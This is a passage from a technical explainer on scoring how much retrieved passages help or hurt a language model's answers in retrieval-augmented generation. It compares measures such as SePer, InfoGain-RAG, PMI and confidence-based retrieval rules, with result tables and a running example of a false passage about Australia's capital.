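| Targeted score, target Sydney | −0.40 | +0.45 |
| Change in log score of Canberra (nats) | +0.693 | −2.197 |

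A false passage that names Sydney as Australia's capital counts as harmful if the target is Canberra and as highly persuasive if the target is Sydney, so the score measures benefit only when the target is the correct answer.

In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately used false targets. They took 500 questions about official languages and put a false statement before each, such as one that Brazil's official language is French. The target was the language in the false statement. Qwen2.5 7B generally had higher scores on the questions where it adopted the false answer. This supports the score as a measure of persuasion, but on these questions a higher score means more harm.

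Another experiment used a target much closer to the truth. Experts had rated sentences from British party manifestos on a left-to-right scale, and the target was their average rating, rounded to a whole number. Adding five examples of expert ratings to the prompt moved the model towards the experts on social policy (average score 0.062) but away from them on economic policy (−0.072). The ratings in the examples were real, so even accurate context can lower agreement with experts. KL would have been positive for both shifts.

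When the target is the correct answer, the simple score equals the change in expected accuracy for a system that samples its answers. The simple score can therefore rise on average while the log score falls.

A context that makes the model overconfident can raise the average probability of the right answer but lower the average log score. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the first is right on 60% of questions, and the model without context always gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. If the context changes these to 0.99 and 0.01 on every question, the average probability of the right answer rises by 0.078. But the average log score falls by 1.175 nats, because the model is now almost certain of the wrong answer on 40% of questions.

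### Grouping answers by meaning

A free-text answer has many correct wordings, so the probability of one exact string understates what the model knows. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, estimate the probability of the right meaning instead:

1. The model writes ten answers to the question without the passage, and the program records the likelihood of each.
2. A small model trained to recognise entailment compares the answers. Two answers that entail each other go into the same group.
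3. The program adds up the probability of the group that matches the reference answer.
4. It repeats these steps with the passage in the prompt and subtracts the first total from the second.

A softer version skips the grouping and weights each answer by how strongly it entails the reference. The score's name is short for "semantic perplexity", which is confusing because the score rises as predictions improve, while perplexity normally falls.

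The method can give partial credit to a document that contains only part of the evidence. One question asks whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion are in the same neighbourhood of Istanbul. Without useful documents, the model wrongly answered "Yes" all ten times. With a document about the mosque, it answered correctly twice and the score was 0.10. With one about the mansion, it answered correctly three times and the score was 0.15. With both, it answered correctly seven times and the score was 0.70.

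Dai and colleagues compared the method with human judgements in two ways. The first tested only how well it matched answers to references. Across ten sets of answers, the entailment model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) against human labels was between 91 and 99, compared with 85 to 95 for simple text matching.

The second test, which used Llama 2 7B, correlated the change in each measure with labels for how useful a passage was. The table shows the results for five of the seven datasets. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning, and ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference.

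| Measure | Uses the right answer | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | No | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Exact match | Yes | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE | Yes | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| SePer, soft version | Yes | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

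SePer has the highest correlation on every dataset, and even ROUGE, a crude measure, does much better than the two entropies. But a reference answer is not enough by itself, since exact match also uses one and does no better overall than semantic entropy, because it gives no credit for partial improvement.

The correlations are good evidence that SePer detects help, but they don't show whether it detects harm. Annotators had marked which passages support the answer, and Dai and colleagues converted these marks into utilities of 1 and 0, dividing the 1 equally among the passages when a question needed several. No passage could have a negative label, however misleading it was. They also removed the questions that the model could already answer, where a passage can do the most damage.

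### Does irrelevant text have zero utility?

Dai and colleagues state that a passage should have zero utility if it is irrelevant or if the model already has the knowledge it needs, and they offer a proof that their measure has this property. They argue that an irrelevant passage adds no information about the answer, so the probability of the right answer stays the same. This assumes the conclusion, because a language model may be affected by irrelevant text that an ideal reasoner would ignore. Dai and colleagues themselves warn in their introduction that a long irrelevant document can lower performance.

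The definition of relevance also makes the proof contradict the formula it is about. A passage counts as relevant if it entails the right answer and irrelevant otherwise, so the passage naming Sydney is irrelevant. The proof therefore gives it a utility of zero, but the formula gives it −0.40.

The paper's measurements also contradict the claim. With a single passage from the search tool Contriever, the average SePer change on Natural Questions was −0.055 for a 7-billion-parameter model, −0.079 for a 13-billion one and −0.116 for a 70-billion one. No average could be negative if relevant passages always had positive utility and irrelevant ones had none, as the theory requires. Contriever's first passage contained the answer only 27% of the time. With ten passages, the averages rose to between 0.060 and 0.091.

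The proof has a similar gap when the model already knows the answer. It uses the fact that a probability of 1 can't rise, but such a probability can still fall. Retrieval hurt performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Dai and colleagues explain that the model could often answer those questions without it. By their account, the utility should have been zero for those questions.

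None of this counts against the formula, which did produce negative values here. Zero utility is a sensible standard for irrelevant text, and SePer can measure how far a model falls short of it.

### Training a reranker to predict the gain

A deployed system has no reference answer, so it can't compute either score. *InfoGain-RAG* instead computes a similar score on training questions with known answers. It then trains a small model to predict, from the question and passage alone, whether the passage will help.

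Document information gain is the model's confidence in the known answer with the document minus its confidence without it. Multiplying token probabilities would give longer answers lower confidence, so the method first averages each token's probability with those of its neighbours, then raises the averages to fractional powers and multiplies the results. In the published settings, the power is 0.48 for each of the first three tokens and 0.4 for each later one.

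The paper divides documents into three classes:

- **Positive gain:** the document makes the model more confident in the right answer.
- **Gain near zero:** the document has nothing useful, or the model already knew what it says.
- **Negative gain:** the document makes the model less confident in the right answer, which the paper attributes to misleading or contradictory content.

For training, a document counts as helpful if its gain is above 0.5 and harmful if its gain is below −0.2. With these cut-offs, no document can count as helpful for a one-token answer unless the answer's probability without the document is below about 0.24. Suppose that "Canberra" is a single token. Its probability of 0.45 without a passage becomes a confidence of 0.68, which can rise by at most 0.32. No passage can therefore count as helpful, including the true one, which has a gain of 0.27. The false passage has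 a gain of −0.44 and still counts as harmful.

Helpful examples therefore come from questions that are hard for the answering model, and harmful ones mostly from easier questions. A model trained only to separate the two classes might rely partly on recognising hard questions. A second training task works against this shortcut by requiring the model to rank helpful documents above harmful ones for the same question. With Qwen2.5 7B as the answering model, accuracy on TriviaQA was 67.6% after training on classification alone, 68.2% after ranking alone and 71.8% after both.

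The result is a reranker, a model that reorders search results, based on RoBERTa-large, which is small by current standards at about 350 million parameters. It scores the top 100 passages from Wikipedia and passes the best four to the answering model, dropping any that score below 0.2. It always keeps at least two, so the answering model never answers without retrieved passages.

The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent. "Search only" uses the search tool's own order, and GTE is a reranker with 7 billion parameters.

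| Dataset | Qwen2.5 72B: search only | GTE | InfoGain-RAG | GPT-4.1: search only | GTE | InfoGain-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.9 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 58.6 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 35.1 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| PopQA | 34.0 | 49.5 | 51.4 | 30.9 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| FM2 (fact checking) | 73.6 | 80.4 | 83.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

These are large gains over the search tool's order, and the small reranker usually beats one twenty times its size. The training questions came from TriviaQA, but results also improve on the other three datasets. The comparison doesn't include the models' accuracy without passages, so some of the gain may come from removing harmful passages.

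The labels depend on one model's existing knowledge, but when the researchers computed the gains with a Llama model instead of Qwen, TriviaQA accuracy changed by only 1.1 to 3.3 points. It rose for some answering models and fell for others.

The paper acknowledges that document information gain cannot identify factual errors. A document that states the right answer among several falsehoods can still have a high gain. The trained reranker is more seriously limited because it no longer has the answer. To rank two passages that differ only in naming Canberra or Sydney, it has to rely on whatever its weights contain about Australia. The tests used passages from Wikipedia, where plain falsehoods are rare, so they show little about how the reranker handles false passages.

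### Scoring the question instead of the answer

Another substitute for the answer is the question itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measure how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the question's text:

PMI = log [p(question | context) / p(question)]

The model only has to read the prompt, which added 0.8 seconds in tests, while writing an answer took 10 seconds.

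They link this quantity to accuracy with an assumption in two parts. Given the context and the right answer, the question is as probable as it is given the context alone. Given the context and a wrong answer, it is as probable as it is with no context. Bayes' rule then gives

log odds of the right answer = PMI + C

where C is the log odds of the right answer given the context, before the question appears. C can change with the order of the documents, so the order with the highest PMI need not give the best odds.

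The two parts of the assumption are also hard to reconcile. Let r be the probability of the right answer given the context. If all the probabilities come from one joint distribution, averaging over right and wrong answers gives

p(question | context) = r p(question | context) + (1 − r) p(question)

This can hold only if r is 1, meaning the context already determines the answer, or the PMI is zero, meaning the context has no effect on the probability of the question. The derivation therefore adds little support for the method, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

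Liu and colleagues tested this by rearranging a fixed set of documents. On Natural Questions, where one of the 20 documents contained the answer, using the order with the highest PMI instead of random orders raised accuracy from 62.9% to 65.2% for Mistral 7B and from 47.7% to 51.3% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A second method identifies the document that raises PMI most when it is near either end of the prompt, and puts that document first. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 65.7% for Mistral and 51.4% for Llama.

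On ELI5, where the answers are long explanations, both methods gained less than one point. In 6 of 30 comparisons on that dataset, the order with the lowest PMI gave better answers than the one with the highest.

Liu and colleagues justify their assumption by supposing that the context contains the right answer. If it does, a document that makes the question more probable is likely to be the one that answers it. But a false passage about Australia's capital would also make a question about the capital more probable, so PMI is better suited to finding the relevant document than to deciding whether to believe it. Rearranging the same documents can't test whether to believe them.

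### Asking the model whether it knows

Isoda (2026), in *SKILL-RAG*, uses a model's statement about its own knowledge. The training prompt asks whether the model knows the answer. It must reply "Yes, I know" and give the answer, or reply "No, I don't know". Let f be the fraction of correct answers when the model tries the question repeatedly without documents. The reward is

- 2f − 1 for "Yes" with a right answer;
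- −1 for "Yes" with a wrong answer;
- 1 − 2f for "No".

If the model is usually right, it gets a higher reward for saying "Yes". If f is only 0.2, even a correct "Yes" gets a reward of -0.6, because it was probably a lucky guess, while "No" gets 0.6.

To filter a document, the system splits it into short segments and puts each one before the question. It keeps only the segments that raise the probability of "Yes", however slightly.

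The table gives accuracy in per cent. Self-RAG is the earlier method that trains a model to criticise its own passages.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | SelfAware | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, standard RAG | 69.5 | 56.0 | 50.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, Self-RAG | 72.5 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 39.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, SKILL-RAG | 72.1 | 58.0 | 52.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, standard RAG | 70.7 | 58.1 | 53.0 | 41.3 |
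| Qwen3 8B, Self-RAG | 73.3 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, SKILL-RAG | 73.0 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 41.9 |

SKILL-RAG beats standard RAG in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.6 points, but it trails Self-RAG in five of them. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that SKILL-RAG consistently outperforms existing methods. For both models, its smallest gain over standard RAG is on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

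The method assumes that a segment which makes the model more likely to output "Yes, I know" also makes it more likely to answer correctly. The training doesn't ensure this, because Isoda bases the rewards on questions without documents. A model can learn to report accurately on what it remembers and still output "Yes, I know" after reading that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The filter would then keep the false sentence.

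### When size matters and sign does not

A change for the worse can be as informative as a change for the better. To help a model use a long document, *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains a small set of extra weights on the document before the model answers. Only a few training steps are feasible, so the researchers must decide which parts of the document should get the most.

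They divide the document into chunks of 1,024 tokens. For each token, they compare its log probability given all the preceding text with its log probability given only the last 512 tokens. The reference is the token that actually comes next in the document, so the sign of each change shows whether the extra context made that token more or less likely. They discard the sign, average the absolute changes over each chunk, and give more steps to chunks with higher averages.

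Mei and colleagues also tried counting only the positive changes, where the longer context made the actual token more probable. Using absolute values gave results 3–5% better. They argue that a negative change marks a place where the distant text conflicts with the local prediction, and that the model needs training there too. If half the tokens in a chunk gain 1 nat from the longer context and half lose 1 nat, the absolute average is 1 nat but the signed average is zero, even though every prediction depends on distant text.

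With 8 training steps chosen in this way, Qwen3 4B averaged 38.1 across six long-document tasks. An earlier method that spread its training evenly over the document needed 32 steps to reach 38.7.

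## How can a decision rule based on the gap be tested?

To test a rule, the operator of a RAG system first collects questions with known answers. The system answers each question twice, with and without the retrieved passages, and records the gap. A grader marks each answer right or wrong. The operator then chooses the rule's threshold using some of the questions and measures the rule's accuracy on the rest.

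### Four groups of questions

The two marks sort the questions into four groups. This is an invented result for 1,000 questions:

| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
|---|---|---|
| Right without context | 500 (right both times) | 80 (lost) |
| Wrong without context | 200 (gained) | 220 (wrong both times) |

Always using the context gives 700 right answers, or 70%, and never using it gives 58%. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either run produces one, scores 78%. Decision rules can differ in accuracy only on the 280 gained and lost questions, because on the other 720 the two answers are either both right or both wrong.

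*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) proves that a perfect chooser beats the better of the two fixed policies by exactly the smaller of the gained and lost shares. Its accuracy equals the with-context accuracy plus the lost share, or equivalently the without-context accuracy plus the gained share. In the example, the most a rule can gain is 8 points. If context rarely spoils an answer, no rule can improve much on always using it.

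If the system samples its answers, a question can change groups between two identical runs. The tester can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, or run each prompt several times and compare the shares of correct answers. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses the second approach for questions that one model asks another, and measures the change in accuracy separately from the JSD.

### When a rule pays

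Suppose a rule accepts the context in 80% of the gained cases and 50% of the lost ones. It gets 500 + 160 + 40 = 700 questions right, the same as always using the context. The rule separates the two groups better than chance, but it throws away 40 gained answers to rescue 40 lost ones. In general,

accuracy of the rule − accuracy of always using context = (lost cases rescued − gained cases thrown away) / number of questions

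Here the gained cases outnumber the lost ones by 2.5 to 1, so the rule helps only if it rejects the context at a rate more than 2.5 times as high in lost cases as in gained ones. The example rule's rate is exactly 2.5 times as high, so it gives no net benefit in this system. Yet its accept-or-reject decision, taken as the whole signal, has an AUROC of 0.65 for telling gained cases from lost ones, a figure that papers often present as evidence of a useful signal.

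Comparing the rule with random choice can also mislead. If the rule accepts the context on 70% of all questions, accepting it at random at the same rate would score 66.4%. The example rule beats that by 3.6 points but only matches the simplest policy.

A change in the top answer is the signal that takes the least computation, but it can't distinguish gained cases from lost ones. When the system gives its most likely answer, the answer changes in every gained case and every lost case. A rule that goes back to the no-context answer whenever the answer changes therefore gives the same answers as never using the context.

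The model's confidence without context is a harder baseline to beat, and it needs only p0. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that, for deciding when to search, simple uncertainty measures did better than more elaborate methods on questions that need one fact and about as well on questions that need several. A rule based on the gap has to beat such a measure to justify running the model a second time.

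### How often context turns right answers wrong

Dong and colleagues measured both rates for two Qwen3 models. In one setting, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer. In the other, the search tool searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives percentages of all questions, with five passages in the prompt.

| Questions and passages | Model | Right without | Right with | Gained | Lost |
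|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, pool | Qwen3 8B | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Qwen3 8B | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Qwen3 32B | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Natural Questions, pool | Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | Qwen3 32B | 34.8 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

With Wikipedia passages, the 8B model got about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them, compared with 7% with the pools. Someone comparing only the two accuracies in the last row would see no effect, but the passages changed whether the model's answer was marked correct on a quarter of the questions.

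Dong and colleagues then tested a rule that retrieves passages only when the model's confidence in its unaided answer is low. With a limit of two passages per question on average, the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia scored 5.1 points higher under this rule than under the best policy that ignores the question, about 30% of the gain a perfect chooser could have made. With the pools and the same limit, the gain was at most 1.1 points. For the 32B model on Natural Questions, the gain was 3.5 points when an answer only had to contain the expected words, but 0.6 under exact match.

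### Rules that read the passages

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 25,870 questions. Llama 3.1 8B drafted an answer without passages and then revised the draft with them. With one of the three search tools, revision corrected 9.32% of the drafts and changed 3.05% from right to wrong. In one of the latter, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top passage said the same, but it also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model switched to her.

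A second model, trained on about 135,000 questions, determined in advance whether to revise. It allowed 96.0% of the repairs and 46.4% of the harmful revisions. Blocking the remaining repairs lost 0.37 points, while blocking the remaining harmful revisions saved 1.63, for a net gain of 1.26 points over always revising.

The gain was much larger when the choice was between the draft and a fresh answer written from the passages, which is the comparison between p0 and p1. The drafts were right 47.4% of the time and the fresh answers 49.1%. A trained model that chose between them before seeing the fresh answer was right 57.1% of the time.

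These models read the question, the draft and the passages. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues retrained the revision model with the passages hidden or replaced by another question's passages. The model's gain over always revising fell from 1.1–1.3 points to about 0.2. The text of the passages therefore carries most of the useful information, and a single distance between p0 and p1 discards that text.

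None of these tests used KL divergence. The closest published test of a signal from both distributions is in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026). The paper subtracts the highest token entropy in the answer with passages from the highest in the answer without them, then correlates the difference with the change in answer quality. Across 36 combinations of model, search tool, dataset and quality measure, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.56 and was at least 0.35 in 17.

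Much of that spread came from how answer quality was measured. For the same Llama answers to Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.35 under one measure of similarity to the reference answer and −0.02 under another. A trained model given the question, the passages and both answers had higher correlations in every combination, from 0.45 to 0.89.

### Why a threshold may not transfer

A threshold usually looks better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones. When Dong and colleagues tested an 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the difference was 2.6 points if they chose the threshold on 120 questions and 0.5 points if they used 960. They also used samples of 400 questions to pick the fastest policy whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed policy's. In the same setting, the policy they picked was more than one point less accurate than the best fixed policy on the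 remaining questions in 56% of trials.

The final measurement also needs enough questions. If the tester keeps 500 of the 1,000 questions for it, the example rule changes the mark on about 40 of them. The standard error of the difference in score between the rule and always using the context is then about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of one point.

A good threshold can also stop working when part of the system changes. Dong and colleagues' best policy for the 8B model skipped retrieval for 19% of TriviaQA questions with the pools and 61% of the same questions with Wikipedia. For the 32B model with Wikipedia, the best policy skipped retrieval for 86%. The instruction matters too. Under the strict prompt in *In RAG We Trust?*, the model always abstained when given irrelevant passages, so every question it had answered correctly without them would move into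 the lost group.

Harder questions can weaken the signal. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 32B on three sets of 500 medical questions, using AUROC to measure how well the signal predicts whether the answer without passages is right.

| Questions | Right without | Right with | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
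| General health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

On the specialist questions, confidence was no better than chance at identifying right answers. A threshold chosen on the licensing exam could therefore skip retrieval on many questions where retrieval would have helped. When She and colleagues searched for the best threshold on the specialist questions, the one they found always triggered retrieval. Even a perfect rule could have gained little over always retrieving, because retrieval turned only 13 right answers into wrong ones.

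The four groups can also be used to check published figures, because questions gained minus questions lost, divided by the total, must equal the change in accuracy. For the licensing exam, She et al. report 23 questions gained and 17 lost. With 500 questions, accuracy should rise by 1.2 points, but the accuracies they report rise by 2.4.

The test was repeated with five newer models, which stated their confidence in words. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the AUROC fell from 0.87 on the licensing exam to 0.61 on the specialist questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, the AUROC was already close to chance on the licensing exam, so the difficulty of the questions is not the only reason that stated confidence fails.

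### Results for each kind of passage

An average over all passages can hide large effects that cancel. The next table splits the worked example's gained and lost questions by the kind of passage retrieved. The numbers are invented, but they add up to the earlier totals.

| Passage | Questions | Gained | Lost | Gained thrown away | Lost rescued | Net effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
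| Correct | 600 | 190 | 10 | 38 | 3 | −35 |
| Irrelevant | 250 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 17 | +15 |
| False but plausible | 100 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 12 | +12 |
| Outdated | 50 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The rule's gains and losses cancel out only because of this particular mixture of passages. If a better search tool returned only correct passages, the rule would reduce the number of right answers by about 58 per 1,000 questions. If someone planted false pages, the rule would start to produce a net gain. A benchmark such as TriState-Bench likewise measures the net effect only for its own mixture.

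To produce such a table, the tester has to label the passages by hand or plant passages of known kinds. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) used planted documents, written to match 700 multiple-choice questions. With correct documents, all five models scored at least 98.6%. Without documents, Qwen3 32B scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.6%, but with documents that gave a plausible wrong answer, Qwen fell to 29.9% and Claude to 74.7%. A model's accuracy without context is therefore a poor predictor of how it handles false passages.

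Yang and colleagues also report that off-topic filler did almost no harm. But most of the filler documents must still have revealed the answer, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% without documents and about 94% with the filler. The result is therefore little evidence about the effect of truly irrelevant passages.

Outdated passages need their own row because they were once true. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They gave the models the current date and each document's last-edit date, and told them to prefer the most recent information. Adding an outdated passage to a current one still lowered the models' scores by at least 20%.

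An outdated passage may also agree with what the model learned in training. The gap is then small, so a rule that rejects passages with large gaps accepts it. The same rule rejects the up-to-date passage, which produces a large gap because it contradicts what the model learned.

In *HoH*, models did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant passage, because they gave confident wrong answers where they would otherwise have said they did not know. The four-group test counts both responses as wrong, so a tester would need to count abstentions separately to detect this harm.

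### Confidence and sufficiency with context present

Reading KL(p1‖p0) as a benefit assumes that the model is calibrated when it has the context. Recent evidence casts doubt on this assumption, although it mostly concerns the confidence that models state in words. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models three retrieved passages per question. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average.

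They also gave the models a passage with the right answer and two other passages. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, calibration became clearly worse, but average confidence stayed about the same. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that standard uncertainty measures may not rise when the evidence conflicts with the answer. When the added passages were irrelevant, the models' confidence rose, so a rule that treats higher confidence as a sign of good context could accept irrelevant text.

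A model can also judge whether the passages are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer. This judgment doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

Both Australian passages are sufficient by this definition, because each names a city as the capital. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, since a judge without the true answer could not apply a stricter definition. A sufficiency test can therefore flag the passage about wildlife but not the one that names Sydney.

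A system also should not discard every context that fails the test. The larger models in the study still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, partly from parametric knowledge and partly because an incomplete passage can fill a gap in what a model knows. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised the proportion of correct answers among the questions the model did answer by 2–10%.

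### Time, access and reasoning

A rule based on the gap requires running the model both with and without context for every question, so it can't save time by skipping retrieval. In Dong and colleagues' measurements on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, Qwen3 8B took 107 milliseconds to answer without passages and 132 milliseconds to retrieve and read one passage. Doing both in sequence would take 239 milliseconds, 81% more than always using the passage. Running them in parallel, as Tok-RAG does, reduces the delay but still uses extra computation.

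Most of that time goes into generating tokens, so computing the gap from the first token alone is much faster. Dado and colleagues trained a predictor that processes the two prompts without generating any text. Its predictions correlated with the change in answer quality at 0.35 to 0.61. These correlations were well below those of the model that read both answers but usually above those of the entropy difference.

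Many commercial services do not return the probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got them only with reasoning switched off, and got an empty list when requesting output in a fixed format. On Google's forum, the thread *Get logprobs at output token level* describes a similar restriction on a Gemini model. These are users' reports about models that are no longer the newest, so a service's current support is worth checking before planning a rule based on the gap.

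Models that reason at length cause a further problem even when the probabilities are available. Such a model writes a long chain of reasoning r before it answers, and the probability of an answer x is an average over all the chains it might write:

p1(x) = Σ_r P(r | question, passage) P(x | question, passage, r)

By the end of a chain of thought, the model has usually settled on an answer and gives it a probability close to 1. The next-token distribution at that point reflects only that chain, so it can't be used as p1. To estimate p1 and p0, the tester has to run each full prompt many times and count the answers. With 20 runs of each prompt, an estimated probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11. With so few samples, JSD is safer than KL, which can come out infinite.

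The four-group test needs only the two answers and their marks, not probabilities. A tester can therefore use it to compare the fixed policies on any model, and to test rules that use only text, such as one that has a second model read the question, the passages and the draft.
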